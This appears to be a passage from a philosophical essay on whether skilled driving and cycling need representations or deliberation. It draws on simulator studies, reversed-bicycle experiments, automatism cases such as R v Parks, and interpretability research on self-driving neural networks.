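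In an earlier 12-week study by the same researchers, *Driving without awareness* (2011), driving on autopilot was good in one respect, as drivers' speed and lane position quickly became steadier with practice. But *Route familiarity breeds inattention* found drawbacks in three simulator experiments, in which drivers followed a car that braked at random and pressed a button when they noticed pedestrians heading for the road. Drivers who knew the route followed more closely and noticed pedestrians later. Even when the researchers fixed the following distance, these drivers reacted more slowly to events both straight ahead and at the side. The differences disappeared when the researchers made drivers concentrate on driving.

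A commuter who is thinking about a disagreement at work may therefore keep perfectly to the lane but brake late for a bus. Attention contributes to driving even on a road the driver knows well. This is a problem for the view that practised responses and the road explain the whole drive, wherever the driver's attention is, but it fits the view of some ecological psychologists that attention keeps habits flexible.

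### Whether familiar driving relies on stored representations

Charlton and Starkey explain their results with their Tandem Model, in which two processes control driving. A conscious *operating process* handles what is new or difficult. An unconscious *monitoring process* runs all the time and compares what the driver sees with stored representations of earlier drives, especially ones that led to errors or hazards. While the two match, the monitoring process alone can manage most of the driving.

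If this is right, driving on autopilot involves many representations, which is the opposite of what Dreyfus concluded from similar experiences. But the results don't require the model, because over 20 sessions drivers might simply have become disposed to react when the lane looks wrong. A defender of dispositions can argue that even reacting to a *missing* line doesn't require a representation of the line, because drivers can see that bare tarmac looks different from marked tarmac.

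In two of the sessions, the researchers kept every bend and hill the same but changed the trees and landscape and removed all the landmarks. Drivers then rated the road as at least as difficult as they had in the first session. Practice at those bends was evidently not enough to make the drive feel easy, and recognising the surroundings mattered too. This is compatible with Roessling and Fajen's finding that knowing a road makes no significant difference to steering, because the ratings measured how hard the driving felt to people, not how well they drove. Recognition also requires less than recall, since a driver can recognise a farm on seeing it without having been able to picture it beforehand.

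Charlton and Starkey cite a 2007 study by Martens and Fox that did test memory. After five days of practice on a route, drivers remembered its signs better, but on the last day they tended to miss that a priority sign had become a give-way sign. Remembering a sign that is out of sight requires something that stands in for it, so these drivers did represent the route. It is less clear whether those representations guided their driving, because someone with a habit of driving straight through the junction would miss the new sign just as readily, like the person who keeps walking round a sideboard that is no longer there.

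The clearest example of a bare disposition in this research came from outside the simulator. In the simulator, drivers sounded the horn by moving the headlight lever. Several said that in their own cars they often flashed their headlights, or found themselves reaching for the lever, when they saw a Beetle. Like the turn towards the office on a Sunday, this trained response serves none of the driver's present aims.

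### What cyclists can put into words

Many people who have learned to ride a bicycle cannot draw how its parts fit together. Lawson (2006), in *The science of cycology*, asked people to add the pedals, the chain and the missing parts of the frame to an incomplete sketch of a bicycle, and to pick the correct arrangement from four pictures. One group had 81 people, most of whom rarely or never cycled, though nearly all of those had once learned to ride. In this group, 44 per cent made at least one serious mistake in the drawing and 40 per cent in choosing a picture. Many ran the chain round both wheels, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider steered. Others joined the two wheels with a rigid frame, which would make steering impossible.

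Telling a second group to think about how a bicycle works did not help. Keen cyclists did much better, with 9 per cent making a mistake in the drawing, and so did non-cyclists with a real bicycle in front of them, at 16 per cent. The latter result fits Brooks's view, since people who can look at a bicycle have little need to remember one. But nobody has to know where the chain goes in order to balance, so the study is only indirect evidence about riding. It shows that people can be long familiar with a thing, and able to use it, yet have very little explicit knowledge of it.

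Knowledge of countersteering, the brief turn of the handlebars away from a bend, would be a better test because riders actually do it. The evidence here is informal, a magazine's guess rather than a survey. Cycling Weekly's *Does this video prove that most people don't know how bikes work?* suggests that most people, asked how to make a bicycle turn left, would say that you turn the handlebars to the left. That is plausible, and it fits the unawareness of Doyle's riders.

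People can also perform a skill well while holding false explicit beliefs about it. Cricketers learn to keep their eyes on the ball, and expert batters seem to believe that they do. According to studies that Bermúdez cites, their eyes jump ahead to where they expect the ball to bounce, and better batters make this jump sooner. As Dreyfus would expect, the batters' rule does not guide their eyes. But something directs their eyes to a spot that the ball has not reached, and the batters' ignorance of it is no reason to deny that it is a representation.

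### Bicycles that steer backwards

Researchers can also give riders the correct rule and see whether it helps. On a *reversed bicycle*, a gear makes the front wheel turn left when the rider turns the handlebars right. In *Initial development of skill with a reversed bicycle*, Magnard, Macaulay and colleagues (2024) recruited 20 students who could ride an ordinary bicycle but had not ridden one for a year. They explained the reversed steering, demonstrated it, and told the students to turn the handlebars the opposite way from usual. The students then practised for ten minutes on each of eight days, and the researchers measured how far they could ride along a 20-metre path.

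None of the students managed the 20 metres on the first day. By the eighth day, ten had succeeded, five more were improving, and five had made little progress. Scores on tests of working memory and mental flexibility did not predict who would learn. Every student knew which way to turn the handlebars and presumably intended to, but this knowledge and intention were not enough to produce the movement.

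This result limits what explicit knowledge can do, but it doesn't refute the view that skill is knowledge of facts. Pavese and Beddor would say that the students knew the rule but not yet in the practical way that skill requires, like Mary, who has watched the backstroke but can't swim. The students also had an old habit to overcome. The rule might help a complete beginner more, and the researchers recommend testing people who have never learned to ride. A bicycle also falls faster than anyone can consult a rule. On the small asteroid that Harry Collins imagines, it would fall more slowly, and the students might have managed on the first day.

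Practice on the reversed bicycle also made the students worse at riding a normal one. On the fifth and ninth days they had to ride 20 metres on a normal bicycle, and many failed several times before succeeding. Four of the five slowest learners needed between 3 and 13 more attempts on the ninth day than on the fifth, although they still could not ride the reversed bicycle. The skill came back after a few tries, so they had not forgotten how to ride. Four experienced riders, three of whom co-wrote the paper, had practised for at least 12 hours and could switch between the two bicycles without a failed attempt. Even they wobbled more on the normal bicycle than the students had before the experiment.

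To explain this, Magnard and colleagues propose that the brain has a separate *control module* for each bicycle. It selects a module partly by how well the module's predictions match what the rider feels. The two bicycles look and feel alike until the first turn of the handlebars, so the brain first selects the old module. Later both modules become active, and the rider can't manage either bicycle. A defender of dispositions could describe the same results without predictions, as two habits that share a trigger and move the hands in opposite directions.

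Nietschmann and Franklin, in *Learning a reversed bicycle disrupts predictive control*, offer some evidence for prediction. Over four days of practice, they measured how long riders took to steer after the bicycle rolled to one side, and found the delay consistently longer on the reversed bicycle. They infer that people normally anticipate how the bicycle will roll and cannot transfer this ability when the steering changes. If so, Doyle's law, in which the hands copy the tipping of the bicycle a moment later, does not fully describe ordinary riding. But riders who have to hold back an old response before making a new one would also be slow, whether or not they normally predict anything.

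### A learner who solved problems while riding

Christensen and Bicknell (2022), in *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, describe a case in which thinking helped a rider. In the studies above, people either rode or drove without much thought or found that thinking didn't help. The rider was Christensen, who had ridden mountain bikes for several years and road bikes for longer, but still had a beginner's mountain-bike technique. Bicknell, a very experienced rider, taught him to change it as he rode up and down rocky slopes and over logs. Christensen also switched bikes during the study.

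Christensen adapted more fluently than standard theories of skill would predict. According to those theories, including the Dreyfus brothers' five stages, slow, effortful thought gives way to fast, automatic control as people become skilled. Christensen and Bicknell argue that his adjustments were too large for automatic control, which changes gradually with practice, and too quick and complex for thought as those theories describe it.

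Christensen and Bicknell's own explanation is a theory called *Mesh*, which holds that thinking about a skill becomes faster and more specialised as the skill develops. Automatic processes control much of the movement, while the skilled person uses thought to fit the action to the situation and solve problems. On this view, Christensen could work out what to do on a new bike because he understood cause and effect, such as why a feature of the bike or of his technique mattered on a steep descent. They call this understanding a causal representation.

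They also think Christensen's riding does not fit the philosopher Michael Bratman's influential account of intentions, in which a person deliberates, settles on an intention and then stops reconsidering while carrying it out. That account suits a trip to the library, but on a rocky slope Christensen kept judging his plan as he rode, and sometimes changed it or gave it up halfway.

This is good evidence that deliberation and fast riding can go together, as Montero's objection to Dreyfus would suggest. However, it comes from one rider, who helped develop the theory he was testing. Dreyfus could also reply that Christensen was at the stage of competence, where people are supposed to choose plans. The case has little bearing on commuting, because Christensen was deliberating when he worked out how to get over a log, and so was not engaged in skilled coping.

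A defender of dispositions would find the effect of Bicknell's advice harder to explain. People can ride bicycles of different sizes without any explanation, so a practised skill can extend to some new conditions. But when spoken advice changes how someone rides the next slope, the slope and the rider's old habits do not account for the change, just as the road and the driver's old habits did not account for what the driver did after hearing on the radio that a bridge was closed.

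Advice did not always change how Christensen rode, though. He understood one important technique in the abstract and believed he was using it, until Bicknell saw that he was not and corrected him. Davidson had said that people tying their shoelaces know they are moving their fingers in just the way the task requires. Christensen thought he knew this about his own riding, but he was wrong. Christensen and Bicknell conclude that he had failed to connect his abstract representation of the technique with the representations that controlled his movements, which is a practical example of the interface problem. An opponent of representations would say that he had learned to describe the technique before acquiring the habit.

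## Court cases on driving while asleep, in a trance or in hypoglycaemia

Christensen was wrong about how he was riding, but Bicknell was watching and corrected him. After a road accident, there may be no reliable witness to what the driver was doing, and the driver may remember nothing. Courts still have to decide whether the driver was driving in the legal sense.

In English law this question usually arises through the defence of *automatism*. The Law Commission (2012) describes it as a complete defence to any charge for people who were not consciously in control of their bodies at the time, unless they were to blame for getting into that state. A minister told MPs that the defence is available even for strict liability offences, which do not require the prosecution to prove intention or carelessness (Parallel Parliament, *Automatism as a Legal Defence Debate*, 2019). Someone who pleads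 automatism to such an offence must therefore be denying something more basic than intention or carelessness. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, quoted by the Law Commission, thought that these cases lack "a vital link between mind and body", and that many people would therefore say there was not really a human action at all.

### Control and consciousness in the legal test

No statute defines automatism. An often quoted definition by the judge Lord Denning covers two kinds of case. In one, the muscles move without any control by the mind, as in a spasm or reflex. In the other, a person is not conscious of what they are doing, as in sleepwalking. A driver can lose control of a car while fully conscious, for example when attacked by a swarm of bees, a case English lawyers often use as an illustration. A sleepwalker may steer rather well without being conscious, so the result for a sleepwalker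 who drives may depend on whether the court gives more weight to control or to consciousness.

English judges in road traffic cases have mostly asked about control, and have required "a total destruction of voluntary control". Partial or impaired control is not enough for the defence. The procedure has three steps:

1. The defendant points to some evidence of automatism, usually medical evidence.
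2. The judge decides whether this evidence is good enough to consider, and whether the condition counts in law as automatism or as insanity.
3. If it counts as automatism, the prosecution has to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt.

### A van driver with no memory of the crash

In *Hill v Baxter*, a man driving a van in Brighton late one evening passed an illuminated Halt sign and crossed a junction at speed. He hit a car, and the van overturned a short distance further on. In hospital he said that he remembered nothing between being at Preston Circus and searching for his glasses. The magistrates accepted that a sudden illness had made him unconscious, and dismissed the charges. According to LawTeacher's *Hill v Baxter* (2021), the prosecutor appealed, arguing among other things that the driver had shown skill just before the accident.

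In *Hill v Baxter* (1958), the prosecutor won because the judges found too little evidence that the driver had been ill. But Lord Goddard accepted that a man who has a stroke or an epileptic fit might sit in the driver's seat with his hands on the wheel and still not be driving. Mr Justice Devlin said defendants have to produce some evidence because it would be unreasonable to make prosecutors prove in every case that the accused was not sleepwalking, in a trance or blacked out.

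The driver's memory loss did little to help his defence. As with Armstrong's long-distance driver, a gap in memory does not show that he was unconscious at the time, and a blow to the head in the crash could also have caused the gap. The Law Commission says it is "abundantly clear" that failing to remember an incident does not establish automatism.

### A diabetic driver who braked for traffic

People with diabetes who take insulin can develop *hypoglycaemia*, or low blood sugar, which confuses them and can make them lose consciousness. In *Watmore v Jenkins* (1962), magistrates had acquitted a driver who said he had been in this state. The High Court reversed the decision because the evidence did not show a "complete destruction of voluntary control".

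*Broome v Perkins* (1987) shows how strict this requirement is. A diabetic man with low blood sugar drove erratically for about five miles. He veered away from another vehicle and braked behind stationary traffic. When somebody opened his car door he was incoherent, but he restarted the engine, drove home and parked. LawTeacher's *Automatism Cases* (2019) reports that the court held him guilty of driving without due care and attention because these manoeuvres were evidence that he had sometimes exercised conscious control.

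The manoeuvres are good evidence that something was adjusting the car to the traffic, but weaker evidence that the control was conscious, since healthy drivers brake and change gear without noticing. The reasoning also leaves open whether the man had any control during the erratic stretches in between, which presumably made his driving careless.

### A lorry driver in a trance

The driver in *Attorney-General's Reference (No. 2 of 1992)* had driven for six of the previous twelve hours. According to Digestible Notes' *Automatism cases*, he had covered 343 miles when he steered onto the hard shoulder of a motorway and hit a stationary van, killing two people. Tyre marks indicated that he had braked only at the last minute. He blamed a condition called "driving without awareness", which he said came from repeatedly seeing the same things on long, straight, flat roads.

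The jury acquitted the driver. The Attorney-General then asked the Court of Appeal to rule on the law for future cases, which could not undo the acquittal. The driver's own expert had accepted that someone in this state can still steer, and will usually react and return to full awareness when something significant happens. In May 1993 the court ruled that driving in a trance-like state, with reduced or imperfect awareness, cannot support a defence of automatism, as The Independent reported.

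Experts disagreed about what the condition was. In the trade magazine Commercial Motor (1994), the psychologist John Groeger attributed it to long periods of concentration, during which a driver's mind begins to wander. Another psychologist, Denver Daniels, had found it mostly on regular runs. A driver who always moved into the second lane at a certain point to avoid morning traffic would do the same at two in the morning, when the road was empty. On Daniels's description, the lorry driver's state resembles that of the commuter who turns towards the office on a Sunday. Hardly anyone would deny that the commuter was driving, which supports the court's decision.

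### Kenneth Parks's drive

In the early hours of 24 May 1987, Kenneth Parks, a 23-year-old Canadian, drove 23 kilometres to the home of his wife's parents, along a route with seven sets of traffic lights. He killed his mother-in-law with a kitchen knife and seriously injured his father-in-law, then drove to a police station and said he had just killed two people. He had been on excellent terms with both parents-in-law. His defence was that he had been sleepwalking.

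The Supreme Court of Canada's judgment in *R. v. Parks* (1992) describes the testimony of five doctors called by Parks, who all thought that he had been asleep and agreed that a sleepwalker cannot think, reflect or act voluntarily. Asked whether Parks could have stopped, one said that he did not believe so. Another, Frank Ervin, told the jury that during this kind of sleep the cortex, which controls thought and voluntary movement, is in effect in a coma. Deeper structures remain active, and in Ervin's view these evolved to let animals move about and respond to their surroundings more or less by reflex.

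The prosecution had experts in court but chose not to call them, so nobody contradicted this evidence. The jury acquitted Parks of murder, and the judge acquitted him of attempted murder. The Supreme Court had to decide only whether sleepwalking should count as automatism, which leads to a full acquittal, or as a "disease of the mind", which leads to a verdict of insanity. All the judges upheld the acquittal. Three of them said that automatism falls under the requirement that a criminal act be voluntary, and that the prosecution always has to prove the act was voluntary.

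Ervin's account of the brain doesn't fully explain the drive. Nobody inherits reflexes for steering a car or stopping at traffic lights, so if deeper structures were in control, the drive must have relied on skills that Parks had learned. Nobody measured his brain activity during the journey, so the doctors inferred his state from his medical and family history, tests and what they knew of other sleepwalkers.

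He also found his way to a house that was out of sight when he set off. He had arranged to have supper there later that day, but one of the doctors firmly denied that people can form a plan while awake and ensure that they carry it out while asleep. A chain of habits, each starting at a familiar junction, might have taken him there. If not, something in him presumably represented the house. In that case, a representation would have guided behaviour that the jury did not treat as voluntary. This would suggest that representations are not enough for agency, which is compatible with the claim that agency does not need them.

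### Guidance and the power to stop

Parks and the diabetic driver both reached a destination, so both must have fitted their steering to the road. The English court treated the diabetic driver's purposeful steering and braking as evidence of control despite clouded awareness. Parks went free after a longer and apparently more successful drive in the Canadian case, where the court relied instead on what doctors said about his condition. The rulings don't strictly conflict, because they come from different countries and the Canadian judges were not deciding how much control is enough.

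On Frankfurt's guidance account, the car's movements might not show whether the driver was acting, because a mechanism in the driver could have made the adjustments instead of the driver himself. The doctors in effect described Parks's driving this way. A mechanism may also have produced the diabetic driver's braking, but the court did not distinguish what he did from what a mechanism in him did.

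A test based on the power to intervene gives a clearer answer about Parks, who was not acting if the doctor was right that he could not have stopped. By the same test, the lorry driver was acting, because his own expert said he could have regained awareness and taken control. His power to intervene was weaker than that of Frankfurt's coasting driver, because with reduced awareness he could correct only what he noticed, and he noticed the van too late.

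Whether these drivers were acting therefore depends on how much power to intervene a driver needs. If responding to some of what happens on the road is enough, Parks probably had that power too, because he got through 23 kilometres of roads and junctions. If drivers must be able to stop when they want to, the diabetic man may not have been acting either. His braking behind the queue shows that he could stop for traffic, but not that he could have decided to pull over.

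The rulings are also weak evidence against the premise that agency requires nothing that depends on consciousness. Lord Denning's definition excludes people who are not conscious of what they are doing, and the court in *Broome v Perkins* looked for conscious control. Parks's acquittal is consistent with both. The evidence is weak because the judges were deciding whether to blame human beings, who are normally conscious when they act, and did not need to consider whether a system that is never conscious could act.

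### Blame, danger and the cause of the condition

Courts do not always excuse a driver who was unconscious. Someone who falls asleep at the wheel may not be driving, in Lord Goddard's sense, when the car leaves the road, but is usually guilty of having carried on when drowsy. Similarly, a Scottish court in 2000 refused the defence to a man who drove while sleepwalking after drinking, because he had sleepwalked after drinking before. In such cases the court blames the driver for something they did while awake, so the verdict need not depend on whether the later driving was an action. A driver who had no warning may be treated differently. Solicitors Journal's *Sleep apnoea contributed to fatal crash* describes a case in which a jury acquitted a driver with sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing during sleep.

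The cause of a driver's loss of control can matter as much as its extent. English courts treat it as insanity if the cause is internal, such as an illness, and as automatism if the cause is external, such as a blow to the head or a dose of insulin. The Law Commission's *Criminal Liability* (2013) calls the results of this distinction "illogical and strange". According to the Commission, a diabetic with high blood sugar who has not taken insulin can plead insanity despite keeping some control, while one with low blood sugar who has taken insulin can plead automatism only after losing control completely.

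The main reason for the distinction is public safety. Devlin said in *Hill v Baxter* that a loss of consciousness caused by disease may recur, whereas an accidental one probably will not. The Canadian judges also considered how likely Parks was to repeat the violence, and how easily other defendants could fake sleepwalking. A year earlier, in *R v Burgess*, the English Court of Appeal had treated violence during sleep as insanity, on different medical evidence. Grant and Spitz, in *Criminal Law-Defences-Automatism-Accused Killing While Sleepwalking*, complained that the judgments in Parks's case did not satisfactorily clarify the line between automatism and insanity.

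Canadian law has since become stricter. vLex's *R. v. Luedecke (J.)* explains that since the 1999 case *Stone*, judges have had to presume that a disease of the mind caused the automatism unless the evidence persuades them otherwise. Parks had succeeded because the prosecution failed to prove that he had such a disease, so a sleepwalker who made the same drive today could receive a different verdict.

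Civil courts, which decide whether a driver must pay compensation, have reached different results again. In *Roberts v Ramsbottom* (1980), a man drove after a stroke without realising that he was unfit. The court held him liable because he had kept some control. In *Mansfield v Weetabix* (1997), the Court of Appeal excused a lorry driver whose blood sugar had fallen because of a tumour he did not know about. The judges asked what they could expect of a competent driver who did not know he had such a condition, so they could find him not at fault without denying that he was driving.

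Rulings like these are poor evidence of what agency is, because a verdict can change with the cause of the condition, the driver's earlier conduct or the country, even if the driver's control over the car is the same. Judges and juries are assigning responsibility, and they have to protect the public and rely on disputed or one-sided medical evidence. The Law Commission has "little doubt" that policy lies behind the strict approach to drivers.

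In 2013 the Law Commission provisionally proposed replacing the common law defence of automatism. obiterj (2013), a legal blog, reports that the new version would acquit people who "wholly lacked the capacity to control" their conduct, if the cause was not a recognised medical condition. The Law Commission's *The defence of insanity* still calls the case law incoherent, and says that work on a new project will begin when resources allow. Courts continue to apply the old test. *The Defence of Automatism* (Ingram, 2026) describes the acquittal of a driver who had a medical episode at the wheel before a fatal collision, and says the defence requires total loss of voluntary control.

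The proposed wording is closer to Frankfurt's account than the old test is, because people can have a capacity without using it. It would fit the lorry driver, who could have taken over but did not. But a court would still have to decide whether someone has the capacity to control a car if only a loud noise or sudden obstacle would make them use it.

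## What has been found inside machines that drive and ride

The courts had to infer what was going on inside a driver from tyre marks, testimony and medical history. Engineers can record a driving machine's internal states while it steers, change one of them and see what happens. They can also use such machines to test directly whether anything can drive or ride well without deliberating.

Most of these systems are neural networks like Cook's, but with many more units, arranged in layers. Cook set the constants by hand, whereas training gradually adjusts the connections in these larger networks, without anyone writing in steering rules, until their outputs are close to what their designers want.

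### Steering from a picture

Pomerleau, in *ALVINN*, described a network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. It turned what its sensors detected into a direction of travel in three steps:

1. A camera supplied a picture of 30 by 32 dots, and a laser range finder supplied a coarser one that showed how near things were.
2. A layer of 29 "hidden" units, so called because they lie between input and output, combined the signals from all the dots.
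3. Each of 45 output units stood for a different turn, from sharp left to sharp right, and the van took the turn whose unit was most active.

Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads. Each picture was paired with the turn that would bring the van to the middle of the road 7 metres ahead. The van then drove along a 400-metre path through woods at half a metre per second, slower than walking pace. According to Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network*, a later version had only five hidden units and learned from a person's driving.

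ALVINN came close to driving by direct guidance from the road. It had no map or destination, and its only memory was a single unit that recorded whether the road in the previous image was lighter or darker than its surroundings. At a fork, the network might indicate two directions at once, and the van often wavered between them.

Pomerleau also examined the hidden units. In a network trained on roads of one width, a typical unit responded to whole roads in particular positions, while in a network trained on roads of many widths, a typical unit responded to a single edge, such as the left one. The training specified only which way to turn and left open which features to detect.

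Nvidia engineers later took the same approach onto public roads. In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues (2016) trained a nine-layer network on about 72 hours of human driving. The network received one camera picture at a time and produced one number, the curvature of the path the car should take. The engineers also trained it on shifted and rotated pictures, paired with steering that would bring the car back into position within two seconds. Without these, the network would not have learned to recover from small errors, and the car would have drifted off the road. On a typical drive in New Jersey the car steered itself about 98 per cent of the time, not counting lane changes and turns from one road into another.

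When the engineers displayed the activity of the first two layers, the outline of an unpaved road was clearly visible, although they had never trained the network to find outlines. A picture of a forest without a road produced mostly noise. *Robust Behavioral Cloning for Autonomous Vehicles using End-to-End Imitation Learning* (2020) found that the task such a network is trained for affects what it responds to. A network trained to avoid collisions responded strongly to obstacles and only mildly to lane markings, while one trained for simple driving responded mainly to the edges of the road.

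Engineers disagree about whether to call these patterns representations. Bojarski and colleagues did, whereas *On the Road with 16 Neurons* (2020) describes doing without internal representations as both the main appeal of this approach and the main source of its problems. On the definition used here, the road outline is a poor candidate because it could not stand in for an absent road. The Nvidia network worked from one picture at a time, so covering the camera would have left it with nothing to steer by. The lean signal in Cook's bicycle controller has the same limitation.

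Opponents of representations can therefore fairly cite the Nvidia network. It kept a car in its lane for miles without deliberating and without any state that could stand in for a road out of sight. But it did only lane-keeping, the part of driving that already looked easiest to explain without representations, because the engineers had discarded all the recordings in which the driver was doing anything else.

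### Bicycles trained by reward

A machine can also learn without copying anyone. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, wrote a program that learned to balance a bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. At each moment the program received the state of the bicycle, chose an action and received a reward or penalty. Their method, called Sarsa(λ), keeps an estimate of how much reward will follow each action in each state. In its basic form it corrects the estimate after every step:

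**new estimate = old estimate + α × (reward + γ × estimate for the next action − old estimate)**

Here α determines how fast the program learns and γ how much later rewards count. If the bicycle falls, the estimate for the last action goes down. On later rides, this lowers the estimates for the actions that led up to it. The λ in the method's name refers to a way of passing the correction back faster. The program increasingly chooses actions with high estimates. "Shaping", a term from behavioural psychology, means rewarding partial progress before the learner can manage the whole task.

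This is close to Dreyfus's description of how a learner's successes strengthen some responses and failures inhibit others. The program estimates future reward, but it doesn't need to predict how the bicycle will move.

By 2026 engineers were using the same general approach to train a real bicycle robot. *System Design of the Ultra Mobility Vehicle* (Bokser, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes a 23.5-kilogram machine that keeps its balance by moving its heavy upper body. The engineers trained its controllers, called *policies*, in simulation, and these worked on the real robot without further training. The robot can reach 8 metres per second, balance on the spot and ride backwards, which is harder because a bicycle has no natural stability in reverse. It can also turn on the spot by stepping its front wheel quickly sideways, a technique that nobody designed and that emerged in training.

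In *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning*, Fahmi, Ilvonen and colleagues (2026) taught the robot to do wheelies, front flips and jumps onto tables. It succeeded in 94 per cent of attempts at single tables up to a metre high, but only 67 per cent with two tables and 50 per cent with three. Most of the stunts have their own policy, and a separate program, the "orchestrator", switches between policies according to the robot's state, its location and a user's commands. The robot completed 97 per cent of attempts at one sequence, in which it gets up from an upside-down crouch, jumps onto and off a table, does a flip and lies down again.

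The orchestrator works much as Dreyfus suggested plans do when they "simply trigger" skilled coping. When the robot reaches the right place, the orchestrator starts the flip policy, which then runs by itself. But the jumping policy also receives waypoints, which keep guiding the movement after it has begun, as Schlosser thought plans do in people. Both policies get their goals from outside, as Cook's controller got its desired heading.

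The robot shows that trained responses can produce riding far beyond what a commuter can do. Its policies may still contain predictions of how the robot will move, because a network trained only on reward might develop them if they helped. Finding out requires examining what the networks compute internally.

### Reading the future positions of other cars

Researchers can study a network with a *probe*, a simple program trained separately to read some fact from the network's internal activity. In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used probes on three networks. One had learned by imitating recorded human driving, another from rewards in a simulator, and the third by predicting the paths of many vehicles at once. They trained the probes to predict which of 64 squares on a grid around the car a nearby vehicle would occupy one, two, three and four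 seconds later.

A future position is a better test than a visible lane because the network's current input doesn't contain it. A probe might still calculate it from the vehicle's present position and movement, without relying on the network's processing. To check for this, the researchers trained a second set of probes on the networks' raw inputs. The probes on internal activity did better, so the networks had processed the inputs into a form that made the future position easier to predict.

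This is unsurprising for the network that had learned to predict paths, but informative about the other two, which had learned only to drive. However, the improvement for the imitating network was much larger with vehicles that went straight than with those that turned or reversed.

The signal for the nearby vehicle also came too late before collisions, becoming clearly stronger than usual only in the final second. When the researchers removed all the other vehicles, the networks drove worse and left the road more often, although an empty road should be easier. They had evidently come to depend on other traffic in ways unrelated to avoiding it.

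*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (Gagvani, Namikas and colleagues, 2026) examines a network that plans from a single front camera. The network generates 50 possible paths for the next five seconds, scores each one and selects the best. It is a less clear example of skill without deliberation than ALVINN, because comparing 50 paths is at least a simple way of weighing options.

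The researchers used a *sparse autoencoder* to find out what information the network's activity carried. This second network breaks the activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. The features formed four main groups, which matched left turns, right turns, slow driving straight ahead and fast driving straight ahead. The groups identified the intended route with 98.3 per cent accuracy. The network receives the intended route and the car's recent motion as inputs, so this accuracy shows that the information was still present in its activity, not that the network had worked it out.

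The researchers learned more by editing pictures to turn a green traffic light red while keeping the route and the car's past motion the same. In one example, a small set of features changed sharply and the selected path changed from driving on to stopping. Across a larger set of pictures, the image alone explained about 14 per cent of the variation in the features, and its interactions with the route and past motion explained another 18.5 per cent.

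Some engineers hope to use such readings in practice. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) investigates whether a driving network's internal states contain evidence that it is about to fail. Such evidence could be used to trigger a warning.

### Changing the activity to see whether the plan changes

A successful probe shows only that a network's activity carries information, just as tree rings carry information about a tree's age. The network might never use that information. The probe is also trained, so it can be unclear how much of the result comes from the network and how much from the probe.

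Researchers therefore also alter the activity and check whether behaviour changes to match. This tests whether the activity can guide behaviour, which is another part of the definition of a representation. Bechtel's reply about the steam governor relied on the same point. An alteration without a probe would also be hard to interpret, because disrupting a network at random can make a car swerve without showing that the disrupted part represented anything.

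Jeon and colleagues combined the two tests. They changed the early activity about one other vehicle so that it indicated a different future position, then used another probe to read the car's own planned path from a later layer. In one example, the network's activity wrongly indicated where a vehicle driving alongside would go, and the planned path curved away when it should have gone straight. When the researchers corrected the prediction, the planned path straightened. Plans changed in 36 of 59 cases for the imitating network, 37 of 58 for the one trained by reward and 40 of 64 for the one that predicts paths.

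This is the best evidence here for a representation in a network trained only to drive. The altered activity concerned a future event, and the plan depended on it. The activity could also be wrong, which tree rings cannot be. But more than a third of the plans did not change when the activity was altered, and the researchers examined the plans without letting the network drive on them. A stricter experiment would hide the other vehicle behind a lorry, much as Xu hid the road from drivers, and check whether the activity still tracked the vehicle and affected the steering.

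Gagvani and colleagues found a much weaker connection. They strengthened individual features and measured how the planned braking changed. If adding a stop sign to the picture makes a feature more active, strengthening that feature should make the network brake harder. The direction was as expected in 61 per cent of cases, compared with about half for guessing. The correlation between a feature's response to the edited picture and its effect on braking was 0.17, so the response accounted for only about 3 per cent of the variation in the effect. The network was also planning for recorded scenes, so its braking never affected what the camera recorded next.

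A network's parts can also be misleading about how it drives. *ReDrive* (2026) trained a driving network together with a component that predicted how the scene would develop if the car took a given path, then removed that component. The predictions helped shape the finished network, but it no longer makes them explicitly. As with Dreyfus's expert drivers, knowing how the skill was acquired does not settle what guides it now.

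### A theorem about systems with many goals

Probes can examine only one network at a time, but Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any system able to achieve a wide enough range of goals contains a world model, whatever its internal design. They presented the result partly as a reply to Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model.

"World model" has several meanings, including a learned simulator and a program that generates video (*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, 2026). Richens and colleagues use it to mean a set of estimated probabilities for each possible next state, given the current state of the surroundings and an action. By "agent" they mean just a rule that takes a goal and the history so far and returns an action. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues,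 2025) uses a somewhat more demanding notion of "functional agency", which an autonomous car has to some degree and a thermostat lacks.

The proof shows how to recover the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose we want to know how often an automated car skids when it brakes hard at a certain wet bend.

1. We offer the car two goals and let it pursue either. One is to flash its left indicator, then brake hard at the bend 100 times and skid *at most* k times. The other is to flash its right indicator, then brake hard there 100 times and skid *more than* k times.
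2. We note which indicator it flashes. If the car is good at achieving its goals, it will start on the one that is more likely to succeed.
3. We repeat this with different values of k.
4. If the car flashes left whenever k is 20 or more and right whenever k is lower, the chance of a skid is about 20 per cent.

We need only the car's first action each time, and never have to look inside it. If P is the true probability, the error in the estimate is at most

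**√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )**

where n is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence that the agent can handle, and δ is how far its success rate may fall short of the best possible. With P = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the estimate is within about 0.06 of the truth. Reducing the error to a tenth of that takes sequences about 100 times as long.

Agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action are an exception. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can recover the probabilities from such an agent's choices, even if it always chooses perfectly. Suppose one action has a 90 per cent chance of producing the desired result and another has 80 per cent. The best choice would be the same if the chances were 20 and 10 per cent, so the choice does not reveal how likely either action is to work.

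The theorem assumes that the surroundings have a finite number of states, that the probabilities never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. Real roads don't fit these assumptions well, because a car cannot return from a serious crash to the state it was in before. The original proof also assumed that the agent observes everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed these two assumptions and showed that, for agents that don't act at random, a much smaller set of goals is enough.

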